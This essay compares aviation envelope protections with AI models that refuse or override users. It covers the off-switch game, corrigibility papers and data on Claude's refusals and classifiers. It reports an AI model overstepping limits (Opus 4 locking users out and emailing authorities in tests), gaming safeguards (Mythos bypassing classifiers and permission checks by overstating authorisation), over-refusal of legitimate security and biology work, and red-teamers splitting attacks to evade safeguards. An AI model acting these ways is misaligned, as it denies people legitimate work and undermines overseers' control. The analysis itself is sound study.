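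Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts accidents from all causes that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone on board or on the ground. The original A320 family has had 14, or 0.07 per million departures. The 737-600 to -900, which airlines use for similar flights and which has no Airbus-style envelope protection, has had 11, or 0.08 per million. The A320 entered service about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous, which raises its rate. Even so, the protection has made no obvious difference to the overall accident rate, though 25 accidents are too few to rule out a moderate one.

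### The threshold

Whether a machine should override a particular command depends on how likely the command is to be wrong, and on how much harm would come from overriding a correct command or obeying a wrong one. A good safety record or a list of false activations is not enough to decide this.

Suppose that a protection has detected a danger and that the person's command conflicts with its response. Let p be the probability that the command is wrong, given what the machine has measured. Let Lm be the loss if the machine blocks a correct command (the machine's mistake), and let Lh be the loss if it allows a wrong one (the human's mistake). The expected losses are:

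- If the machine overrides: (1 − p) × Lm
- If the machine allows the command: p × Lh

Overriding is better when (1 − p) × Lm is less than p × Lh. Adding p × Lm to both sides gives Lm < p × (Lm + Lh), so the machine should override when

p > Lm ÷ (Lm + Lh)

If allowing a wrong command and blocking a correct one would be equally bad, the machine should override only when the command is more likely wrong than right. If allowing a wrong command would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to a 1 per cent chance that the command is wrong. The patient-controlled pump that blocks extra doses of painkiller is close to this case, since a needless refusal means some minutes of pain and a needless dose could kill. For a patient with a dangerous infection, blocking the right antibiotic could be worse than allowing the wrong one, and the threshold would then be above 50 per cent.

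The threshold can change during a single flight. A needless push on the controls may injure passengers at 37,000 feet but may destroy the aircraft at 300 feet. The A330's two-second delay below 500 feet reflects this difference.

Limiting a protection's authority lowers Lm, which lowers the threshold if an override still prevents all of Lh. If the override prevents only a fraction r of Lh, the threshold becomes Lm ÷ (Lm + r × Lh). If halving the movement of a control halves both the harm of a false activation and the benefit of a true one, the threshold does not change. Limited authority helps when the harm falls faster than the benefit, as it does when a pilot can easily counter the smaller movement.

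Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who study how people and automation share control, have used probability theory to examine when a machine may automatically take authority from a person.

### How often an activation is right

A protection that detects nearly every danger can still be wrong most of the time when it acts. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given its effect. For example, a hypothetical protection might guard against a danger that arises once in 100,000 flight hours, and detect it 99 per cent of the time. In a million hours, the danger arises ten times on average and the protection correctly activates 9.9 times. If we assume for simplicity that the person's command is wrong whenever the danger is real, p then depends only on the number of false activations.

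| Rate of false activations | Correct activations per million hours | False activations per million hours | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, this protection should override in the top row but not in the bottom one. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would change p in the top row by only about a tenth of a percentage point. When the danger is rare, nearly all the improvement must come from reducing false activations.

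A protection in the bottom row could still be worth having if its mistakes did little harm. If blocking a correct command did a twentieth as much harm as allowing a wrong one, the threshold would be just under 5 per cent, and a protection that was wrong in 91 per cent of its activations would pass because it was right in the other 9 per cent. This is why designers can tolerate more false alarms from a warning than from a function that moves the controls, at least until people start ignoring the warning.

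The simplifying assumption does not always hold, because a protection can activate correctly even when the pilot's command is sound. When Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River, the danger of a stall was real, but he was right to ask for as much lift as the wing could give. Such cases make p lower than the table suggests.

The inquiry into flight 548 found ten incidents between 1965 and 1973 in which a Trident's stick pusher had operated. Two were on the ground or early in the take-off run. Of the eight in flight, four were certainly genuine and a fifth very probably was, which puts p at about 63 per cent. With so few incidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 25 to 91 per cent.

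The timing of the false pushes strengthens the case for trusting the pusher. Two of the three happened on one aircraft in February 1966, and the third came after the accident. No Trident had made a false push in flight in the six years before flight 548. The inquiry concluded that pilots should believe the pusher, but doubted that anyone had explained to them clearly enough why it was more reliable than the shaker. It also thought that expecting the crew to leave the pusher alone in the conditions on flight 548 was probably asking too much.

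### Resistance as evidence

A person who resists an automatic protection may be mistaken or may know something that the sensors did not detect. The machine can use this resistance as evidence of a false activation if people resist false activations more often than true ones.

Suppose operators resist 90 per cent of false activations and 30 per cent of true ones. In the top row of the table, the odds that an activation is correct are 9.9 to 1. Resistance is three times as common when the activation is false, so when operators resist, the odds fall by a factor of three to 3.3 to 1, and p falls from 91 per cent to about 77 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the machine should still override.

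In the middle row, the same resistance lowers p from 50 to about 25 per cent, and the machine should give way. An operator's resistance therefore matters most when the sensors are inconclusive. In the top row, a lack of resistance would raise p to nearly 99 per cent, because 70 per cent of operators accept a true activation but only 10 per cent accept a false one.

Aircraft designers have handled pilots' resistance to automatic systems in very different ways. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s but did not stop MCAS. The captain of Lion Air 610 could repeatedly trim against MCAS without making it less likely to activate again. At Bilbao, pulling harder made the protection more likely to activate.

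There are good reasons not to let the pilot override the protection automatically. The Trident inquiry heard from two pilots who realised only while giving evidence that a stall warning they had dismissed as false had probably been genuine. If operators resist true activations 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, resistance lowers p in the top row only to 87 per cent. The Colgan captain first pulled too quickly to have judged whether the sensors were right. Continued resistance doesn't prove much either, because he kept pulling through three activations of the pusher.

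Agreement between two pilots is also weaker evidence than it appears. If their judgements were independent, a second pilot's resistance would divide the odds by three again and bring p down to about 52 per cent. But both pilots usually see the same instruments and feel the same movements, so they are likely to make the same mistake. Two frozen vanes that agree are misleading for a similar reason.

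### The off-switch game

Artificial intelligence researchers have studied a version of this problem in which the command is to switch the machine off. A system that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give such a system a reason to leave the switch enabled.

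Their game has two players, a person and a robot whose only aim is to benefit that person. The robot has an action in mind but is uncertain how much the person would value the result. It has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the person.
- Announce the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off.
- Switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits for a person who knows the true value and never errs, the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

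Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and the bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 when e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. A robot that benefits the person should therefore wait for someone who errs 10 per cent of the time, because waiting is then worth 7.9, but not for someone who errs 30 per cent of the time, because waiting is then worth 5.7.

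Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result for a person who always chooses correctly. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, because the robot learns which from the person's decision. It would learn nothing about the action from being switched off by a lightning strike, so it would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

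The more confident the robot is that its action is right, the less reason it has to wait for a person. If the chance of the bad outcome falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the person's error rate. The robot should then wait only for a person who errs less than 2 per cent of the time. That is reasonable if the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

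Designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. If they program the robot in the example to treat the two outcomes as equally likely, it will wait for anyone who errs less than a third of the time. With a person who errs 30 per cent of the time, it gets 5.7 on average by waiting, compared with 7 if it had acted at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

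Their analysis of human error makes the convenient assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The accidents give reason to doubt this. The Colgan captain, for example, made his mistake when the stakes were highest, and stress may have contributed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both this assumption and the bell-shaped uncertainty in the original calculations typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of belief and error.

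The game also assumes that the robot gets new information only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Later papers, including *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), extend the game.

### Whether robots should be obedient

The same argument applies to orders in general. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The value of each action the robot could take depends on several features, and only the person knows how much each feature matters. The robot estimates this from past orders, then takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the person has just ordered a different one.

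A buyer who has ordered the cheaper of two identical parts 50 times and then orders the more expensive one has probably made a mistake, and a robot that sends the cheaper part will do better than one that obeys. Milli and colleagues proved that, with a correct model, the best possible robot of this kind does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It obeys every order if the person never errs. If the person sometimes errs, it does better than the obedient robot, and all of that advantage comes from the orders it disobeys.

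The advantage can turn into a loss if the model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, the buyer may now be in a hurry and choose the more expensive part because it will arrive a day sooner. A robot whose model has no feature for delivery time will treat the order as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still learned to do better than one that always obeyed.

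The Philadelphia drug alert did not account for the risk of leaving an infection untreated, and more data on bleeding would not have corrected this.

Milli and colleagues proposed a way to detect such gaps. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether any plausible weights would make that order the best choice. If its model is complete, it can nearly always find such weights. If it often fails, the model probably lacks a feature and the robot should go on obeying. A similar check might have helped in Philadelphia, where the hospitals could have examined why doctors ordered the combination before blocking it. The robot's check needs ten orders, though, so it is of little use in an emergency that happens once.

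They advise eventually building robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but for now making them "err on the side of obedience". This is sensible when a wrong order does limited or reversible harm. Colgan 3407 shows the drawback when a wrong order can kill people within seconds. Lh is then large, so the threshold for overriding is lower.

Even the actions of a person who never errs may not reveal enough about that person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that arises when the best action for one goal is also a best action for another. Suppose two goals are equally likely at the start. Only one action suits the first goal, while that action and one other suit the second equally well. Someone with the second goal would choose the shared action half the time, so seeing it raises the probability of the first goal to only two thirds, however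 rational the person is. Similarly, a pilot who pulls back to avoid a hill and a pilot who pulls back in alarm at a stall warning make the same movement, so a computer that measures only the stick cannot tell them apart.

### How a wrong model defeats the calculation

All these calculations depend on the machine's own estimates. If a programming error makes the robot in the off-switch game score the −20 outcome as +20, it values acting at once at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. Because both outcomes look good, any decision to switch it off is a mistake according to its model. It values waiting at 11 × (1 − e), which is never more than 11, so by its estimate there is no benefit in waiting even for a person who is always right. The true value of acting is still 7, and waiting for that person would be worth 9.

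*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) developed this objection. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values from what the person does. In Carey's example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 half the time and −50 otherwise. The system also has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that makes it score the −50 as +54.

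In 5 per cent of cases, the system has the error and the risky action is disastrous. The faulty system takes that action whatever the person orders, because it scores both possible outcomes above 1. These cases subtract 2.5 from the average outcome. The remaining 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2. The system is therefore harmful on average no matter how well the person gives orders.

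Adding an off switch makes no difference if the system decides whether to respond to it. The faulty system scores every way of continuing above the zero it would get for shutting down, so it continues. Carey then supposed that the programmers had made obeying the shutdown command a fixed rule. The person can now order the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one. A working system produces 1 and a faulty one produces 0, so the average rises to 0.9.

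That gain disappears if the system can avoid the point at which the person is able to press the button. Carey tried two repairs:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty system shut down, but it makes the working one shut down as well, so nobody benefits from either.
- A reward equal to what the system expected to gain by continuing works if avoiding the button costs the system something. If avoiding the button brings even a slight gain, the system avoids it.

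The theorems of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues remain correct, but they assume that the machine's estimates are sound. Carey argues that people most need an off switch when that assumption is false. Both groups had partly recognised this danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident system would be hard to correct and left wrong models for future work, and Milli and colleagues studied models with missing features.

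The threshold for protective automation is vulnerable in the same way. Before Qantas 72, Airbus estimated that such a dive would happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but the estimate left out the kind of fault that occurred. An engineer who put that figure into Bayes' rule would have concluded that an activation was almost certainly correct. On Lufthansa 1829, the computers used the readings from two frozen vanes instead of the accurate one. A more careful calculation from the same assumptions would not have exposed the error in either case.

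Carey recommended making shutdown depend on as little as possible, such as one small, verified module, rather than on the system's whole model of what people want. The air-data switches on Lufthansa 1829 worked roughly this way, because the pilots could use them to disable the stall protection whatever angle of attack the computers had measured.

However, in Carey's game shutting down is always worth zero, so a person who presses the button by mistake loses only what the system would have achieved. The Trident's lever was also a simple override that worked whatever the probes measured. Pulling it on flight 548 removed the protection when the aircraft was close to a stall and less than 2,000 feet up. An unconditional off switch is much easier to justify for a machine that can stop without putting anyone in danger.

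## AI models that refuse or override their users

AI companies also have to decide when a machine should not do what a person asks. A model that can only chat can refuse a request but cannot override the user. Developers now give many models tools to run commands and send email. These models, called agents, can lock users out of their own systems or report them to the authorities before they have time to object.

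Most of the detailed evidence on both behaviours comes from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. It publishes a test report, called a system card, with each release. Since June 2026 it has offered its most capable model both as Claude Fable, which is open to everyone and has extra safeguards, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for approved users. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and has an interest in favourable results, but the system cards include many unflattering ones.

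### How a request gets refused

Claude learns to refuse during training. Anthropic trains it partly on human feedback. People judge answers, and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If people prefer that the model declines to help build a bomb, it learns to decline that request and similar ones. Nobody writes down exactly how similar a request must be, so users cannot look up the limit.

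Separate software can also block a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes such a system for cybersecurity. A probe reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a conversation, and picks out conversations that seem related to hacking. A second AI model, the classifier, then examines those conversations, and its result and the probe's together determine whether they are blocked. On most interfaces, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

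A classifier works much like a sensor with a threshold that Anthropic can move. To miss fewer harmful requests, the classifier also blocks what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 requests are malicious. At one setting, the classifier blocks 90 of them, along with 200 harmless requests. At a more cautious setting, it blocks 99 malicious requests and 2,000 harmless ones. The more cautious setting stops nine more malicious requests but also blocks 1,800 more harmless ones, or 200 for each additional malicious request stopped. It is worthwhile only if letting a malicious request through does more than 200 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

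The harm from a model that is good at hacking could be that lopsided. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a program that exploits a known security flaw in the core of Windows.

The comparison with a sensor is limited because the text a classifier reads may not reveal the user's purpose. A better vane would measure the angle of attack more accurately, but a security researcher and a criminal can type the same words. Anthropic therefore relies on indirect signs, as Airbus did when it used the load on the wheels to detect a landing. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not in the compiled form that runs on a computer, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to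 examine compiled programs, but the classifier blocks them too.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and responds to each group differently. "Dual-use" work can serve attack or defence. For users without special access, Fable 5.1's classifiers are meant to block only the first two groups.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

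In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38 per cent of them. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, contains 80,000 such prompts. Models that rejected more of its toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones.

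Anthropic's own test uses harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 gives the example of asking how to store ammunition correctly at home. The version for Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and a set of harmful prompts covers the same areas. Anthropic tests each model on the API, the direct connection that programmers use, with no standing instructions. It also tests the model on claude.ai, the consumer service, with standing instructions that include advice on safety.

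| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

In every row, the instructions on claude.ai made the model handle harmful requests more safely but refuse harmless ones more often. For Fable 5.1, they cut the share of harmful requests that it mishandled from about 5.3 to 0.5 per cent, but it began refusing about one harmless request in 300. Billings described the same tradeoff for cockpit warnings. Anthropic also found it between model versions. In cyber-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate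 ones.

A better model, like a better sensor, can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Sonnet 5 and handled slightly more harmful ones safely.

These rates are far below Llama 2's 38 per cent. The prompts differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the improvement is probably real. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic ran the test without the classifiers it uses in the released product, so the table includes only the model's own refusals and not the requests the classifiers would have blocked.

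Anthropic tested the classifiers differently. It took a sample of cyber-related sessions from two earlier models, used an AI model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of those each set of safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Real sessions are better evidence than invented prompts, but if the AI model misclassified some defensive sessions as attacks, the test would have missed the cases that are hardest to judge.

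### What mistaken refusals cost

Security researchers complained as soon as Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, wrote that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic had conceded at the launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

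At the same time, Anthropic was reporting very low rates of over-refusal for Fable 5. Both accounts can be right if the test measured the model without its classifiers, as it did for Fable 5.1, because the reported rates would then exclude any requests the classifiers blocked.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance, a cleaner comparison than any aircraft investigation had. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

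paddo also describes an earlier episode in which users were convinced that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Outside testers found that the model had not changed, and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. These users were in the position of the SAS 751 crew, who saw the effects of a system they did not know about. A plain refusal at least tells people to look elsewhere, whereas someone who unknowingly gets a weaker model's answer may rely on it.

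Biologists ran into similar blocks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false positives. This stated reason suggests that the company had come to see most of the earlier blocks as unnecessary, though it may have decided to accept more risk. It continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which also matter for developing vaccines and antidotes.

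There is less evidence about patients and other people at risk. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45 per cent of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm. The way Anthropic scores the model's answers may do more harm than these refusals. In one test the model declined to name a drug dose for an injection but explained how to make an injection safer. The grading is deliberately strict and flags many answers like this as harmful because of their procedural detail, even when they discourage drug use. Such advice might protect someone who is going to inject anyway. A developer that trains its models to do well on this measure could remove useful advice and record an improvement, much as the Philadelphia trial counted a delayed antibiotic as a success.

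None of these reports connects a refusal to a successful cyberattack or an injured patient. Such harm would be hard to trace, because a defender who gives up on a task after a refusal leaves no physical evidence to investigate.

### Access by credential

One way to reduce mistaken refusals is to find out who is asking. Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in May 2025, and this arrangement is now central to how it sells its best models. On 9 November 2026 it released the same model in two versions, Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5.2 with more permissive ones. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, confirms that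 the safeguards are the only difference.

A credential gives the developer information that the conversation lacks. It lowers the probability that a request is harmful, so the developer can allow requests that it would block from a stranger. A user's stated profession is weaker evidence because anyone can claim one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, and treated this as a fault.

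But the credential confirms only who the user is, not what a particular request is for. An approved organisation may employ a dishonest person or have its account stolen. Applying also takes time, and independent researchers and small charities may find it harder than large companies to prove they are legitimate. Some of the Philadelphia doctors did not bypass their alert even though doing so took only a phone call.

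Anthropic also offers Claude Security, a product for business customers that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. The product limits the model to this one purpose instead of limiting who can use it, so it would not help an approved biologist.

### When Claude Opus 4 acted against its users

The clearest examples of overriding come from tests that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Testers placed the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and gave it access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". It frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems it could reach and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. With subtler instructions, it took similar but less extreme actions.

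In one test the model worked as an assistant at a fictional drug company. While answering a simple question from a simulated user, it found only loosely related evidence that the company planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial from the American drug regulator. It emailed the regulator and a government inspector, and copied in a news organisation, before the user could intervene. Its instructions were to follow its conscience even where this conflicted with normal procedures.

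Locking users out is an override because it blocks whatever they try to do next. The email did not block a command, but the user could not take it back. Anthropic had written the fraud into the scenario, so the test does not show the model overriding someone who was right.

Anthropic warned that such action, though perhaps appropriate in principle, could misfire if the agent had "incomplete or misleading information". Suppose the fictional company had committed no fraud and had already reported the 55 missing events to the regulator in a separate file that the agent could not open. The agent would have seen the same evidence and sent the same email, reasoning soundly from bad data, as happened on Qantas 72.

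How often this happens in ordinary use is much less certain. Anthropic searched 414 test conversations per model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Opus 4, 45 for Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. The difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 could easily be due to chance, although Opus 4's actions were often more extreme. The conversations were designed to provoke odd behaviour, so Opus 4's 14 per cent rate is weak evidence of how often it acts this way in ordinary use.

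VentureBeat reported a public backlash to the findings. The model needed both the tools and a prompt that encouraged it to act, so ordinary chat users had little to fear. Companies that deploy agents have more reason for concern, because they give the agents tools and often tell them to take initiative.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe Claude's intended values and behaviour, asks the model to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes would be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still raise concerns or decline to take part, so in effect it is told to refuse where Opus 4 had sometimes overridden its users. A model that follows this guidance will not report fraud outside the conversation, even when the fraud is real.

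Anthropic's tests found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to get round steps that required a person's approval. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. In fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In each case it was trying to finish the user's task. Unlike the automatic systems in the aircraft accidents, an agent that bypasses an approval step is ignoring a protection that people put in place for themselves.

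### The dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits by contract. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

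The argument has some merit. Armed forces that depend on a model need to know that it will work in an operation, and a supplier that can change the model might change what the model refuses to do. Billings objected to hard limits in aircraft for similar reasons. Elected governments also have a stronger claim than private companies to decide how a country defends itself.

But the Pentagon knew about the restrictions Anthropic asked for before agreeing to anything, unlike with a hidden function, and could have bought from another supplier. A company may also have good reason to consider its product too unreliable for a particular use, as an aircraft maker does when it sets a maximum speed. The security argument would apply to any supplier that can update its models, whatever its views on weapons. The government could answer that a supplier with known objections is more likely to act on them.

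The courts have not settled the matter. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company requested a rehearing on 13 October, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Neither court ruled on whether the restrictions were wise.

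### How far the comparison with MCAS holds

Some writers use the 737 MAX crashes as a warning about AI. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) draws lessons for AI agents from Tesla's Autopilot and MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control system. It presents both as machines with more autonomy than their designers had matched to human needs, and points to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the lack of pilot training and the difficulty of overriding the system by hand.

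Those three faults were real, but other parts of the argument are weaker. Tallam describes the failures as goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system wrongly applies what it learned in training to a new situation, but MCAS followed a fixed rule and had learned nothing. Tallam also faults MCAS for being unable to adapt, unlike systems that learn from feedback. With the same broken sensor, an adaptive system would have adapted to false data, and pilots would have found it even harder to predict.

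It is better to compare AI agents with these automatic protections by what each can observe. An agent gets most of its information about the world from the documents and messages it receives, and acts on them as MCAS acted on readings from a single angle-of-attack vane. An agent may be more vulnerable, because an attacker can plant a false document or hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read, whereas ice and birds disable sensors by chance. Users may also be unable to see the rule that stopped them, as the Fable 5 users were, or to reach anyone who can change the decision.

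The first of three strong objections to extending this to refusals is that a refused user usually has time to try something else. A programmer whom Fable blocks can use Opus, a competitor's model or a search engine, and is often no worse off than before Fable existed. In an emergency, though, there may not be time. A defender trying to contain a spreading attack may lose the system while looking for another tool, and the refusal then does as much damage as an override.

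Second, some users are malicious, whereas the pilots in these accidents were all trying to land safely. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, and the company's testers spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, they split an attack into pieces that each looked innocent. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker AI model. Designers of an angle-of-attack vane do not have to plan for deliberate deception. A rule that always gave way when the user insisted, as the redesigned MCAS gives way to a firm pull, would not stop such users.

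Third, unlike MCAS, a model can ask what the user is trying to do, or explain why it is declining and suggest another approach. However, a separate classifier that blocks a request does not ask the user anything first, so it is closer to older systems like MCAS.

The accidents therefore bear on AI in different ways:

| Case | Bears on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia drug alert | Refusal | The rule ignored the doctor's reasons, and some doctors did not use the way round it |
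| Lufthansa 2904 | Refusal in an emergency | Indirect signs misled the system, and the crew had no other way to get the spoilers |
| SAS 751 | Undisclosed safeguards, and override | People could not correct a system they did not know about |
| Iberia 1456 | Override | The rule treated a harder pull as more reason to intervene |
| Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829 and the two 737 MAX crashes | Override | The system acted on false data, and people could not easily stop it |
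| Flight 548 and Colgan 3407 | Both | The person was wrong and the protection was right |

The most alarming accidents in the table are cases of override, so they are poor evidence against a chat model that declines too many questions, but much better evidence against letting an agent lock people out based on a few documents.
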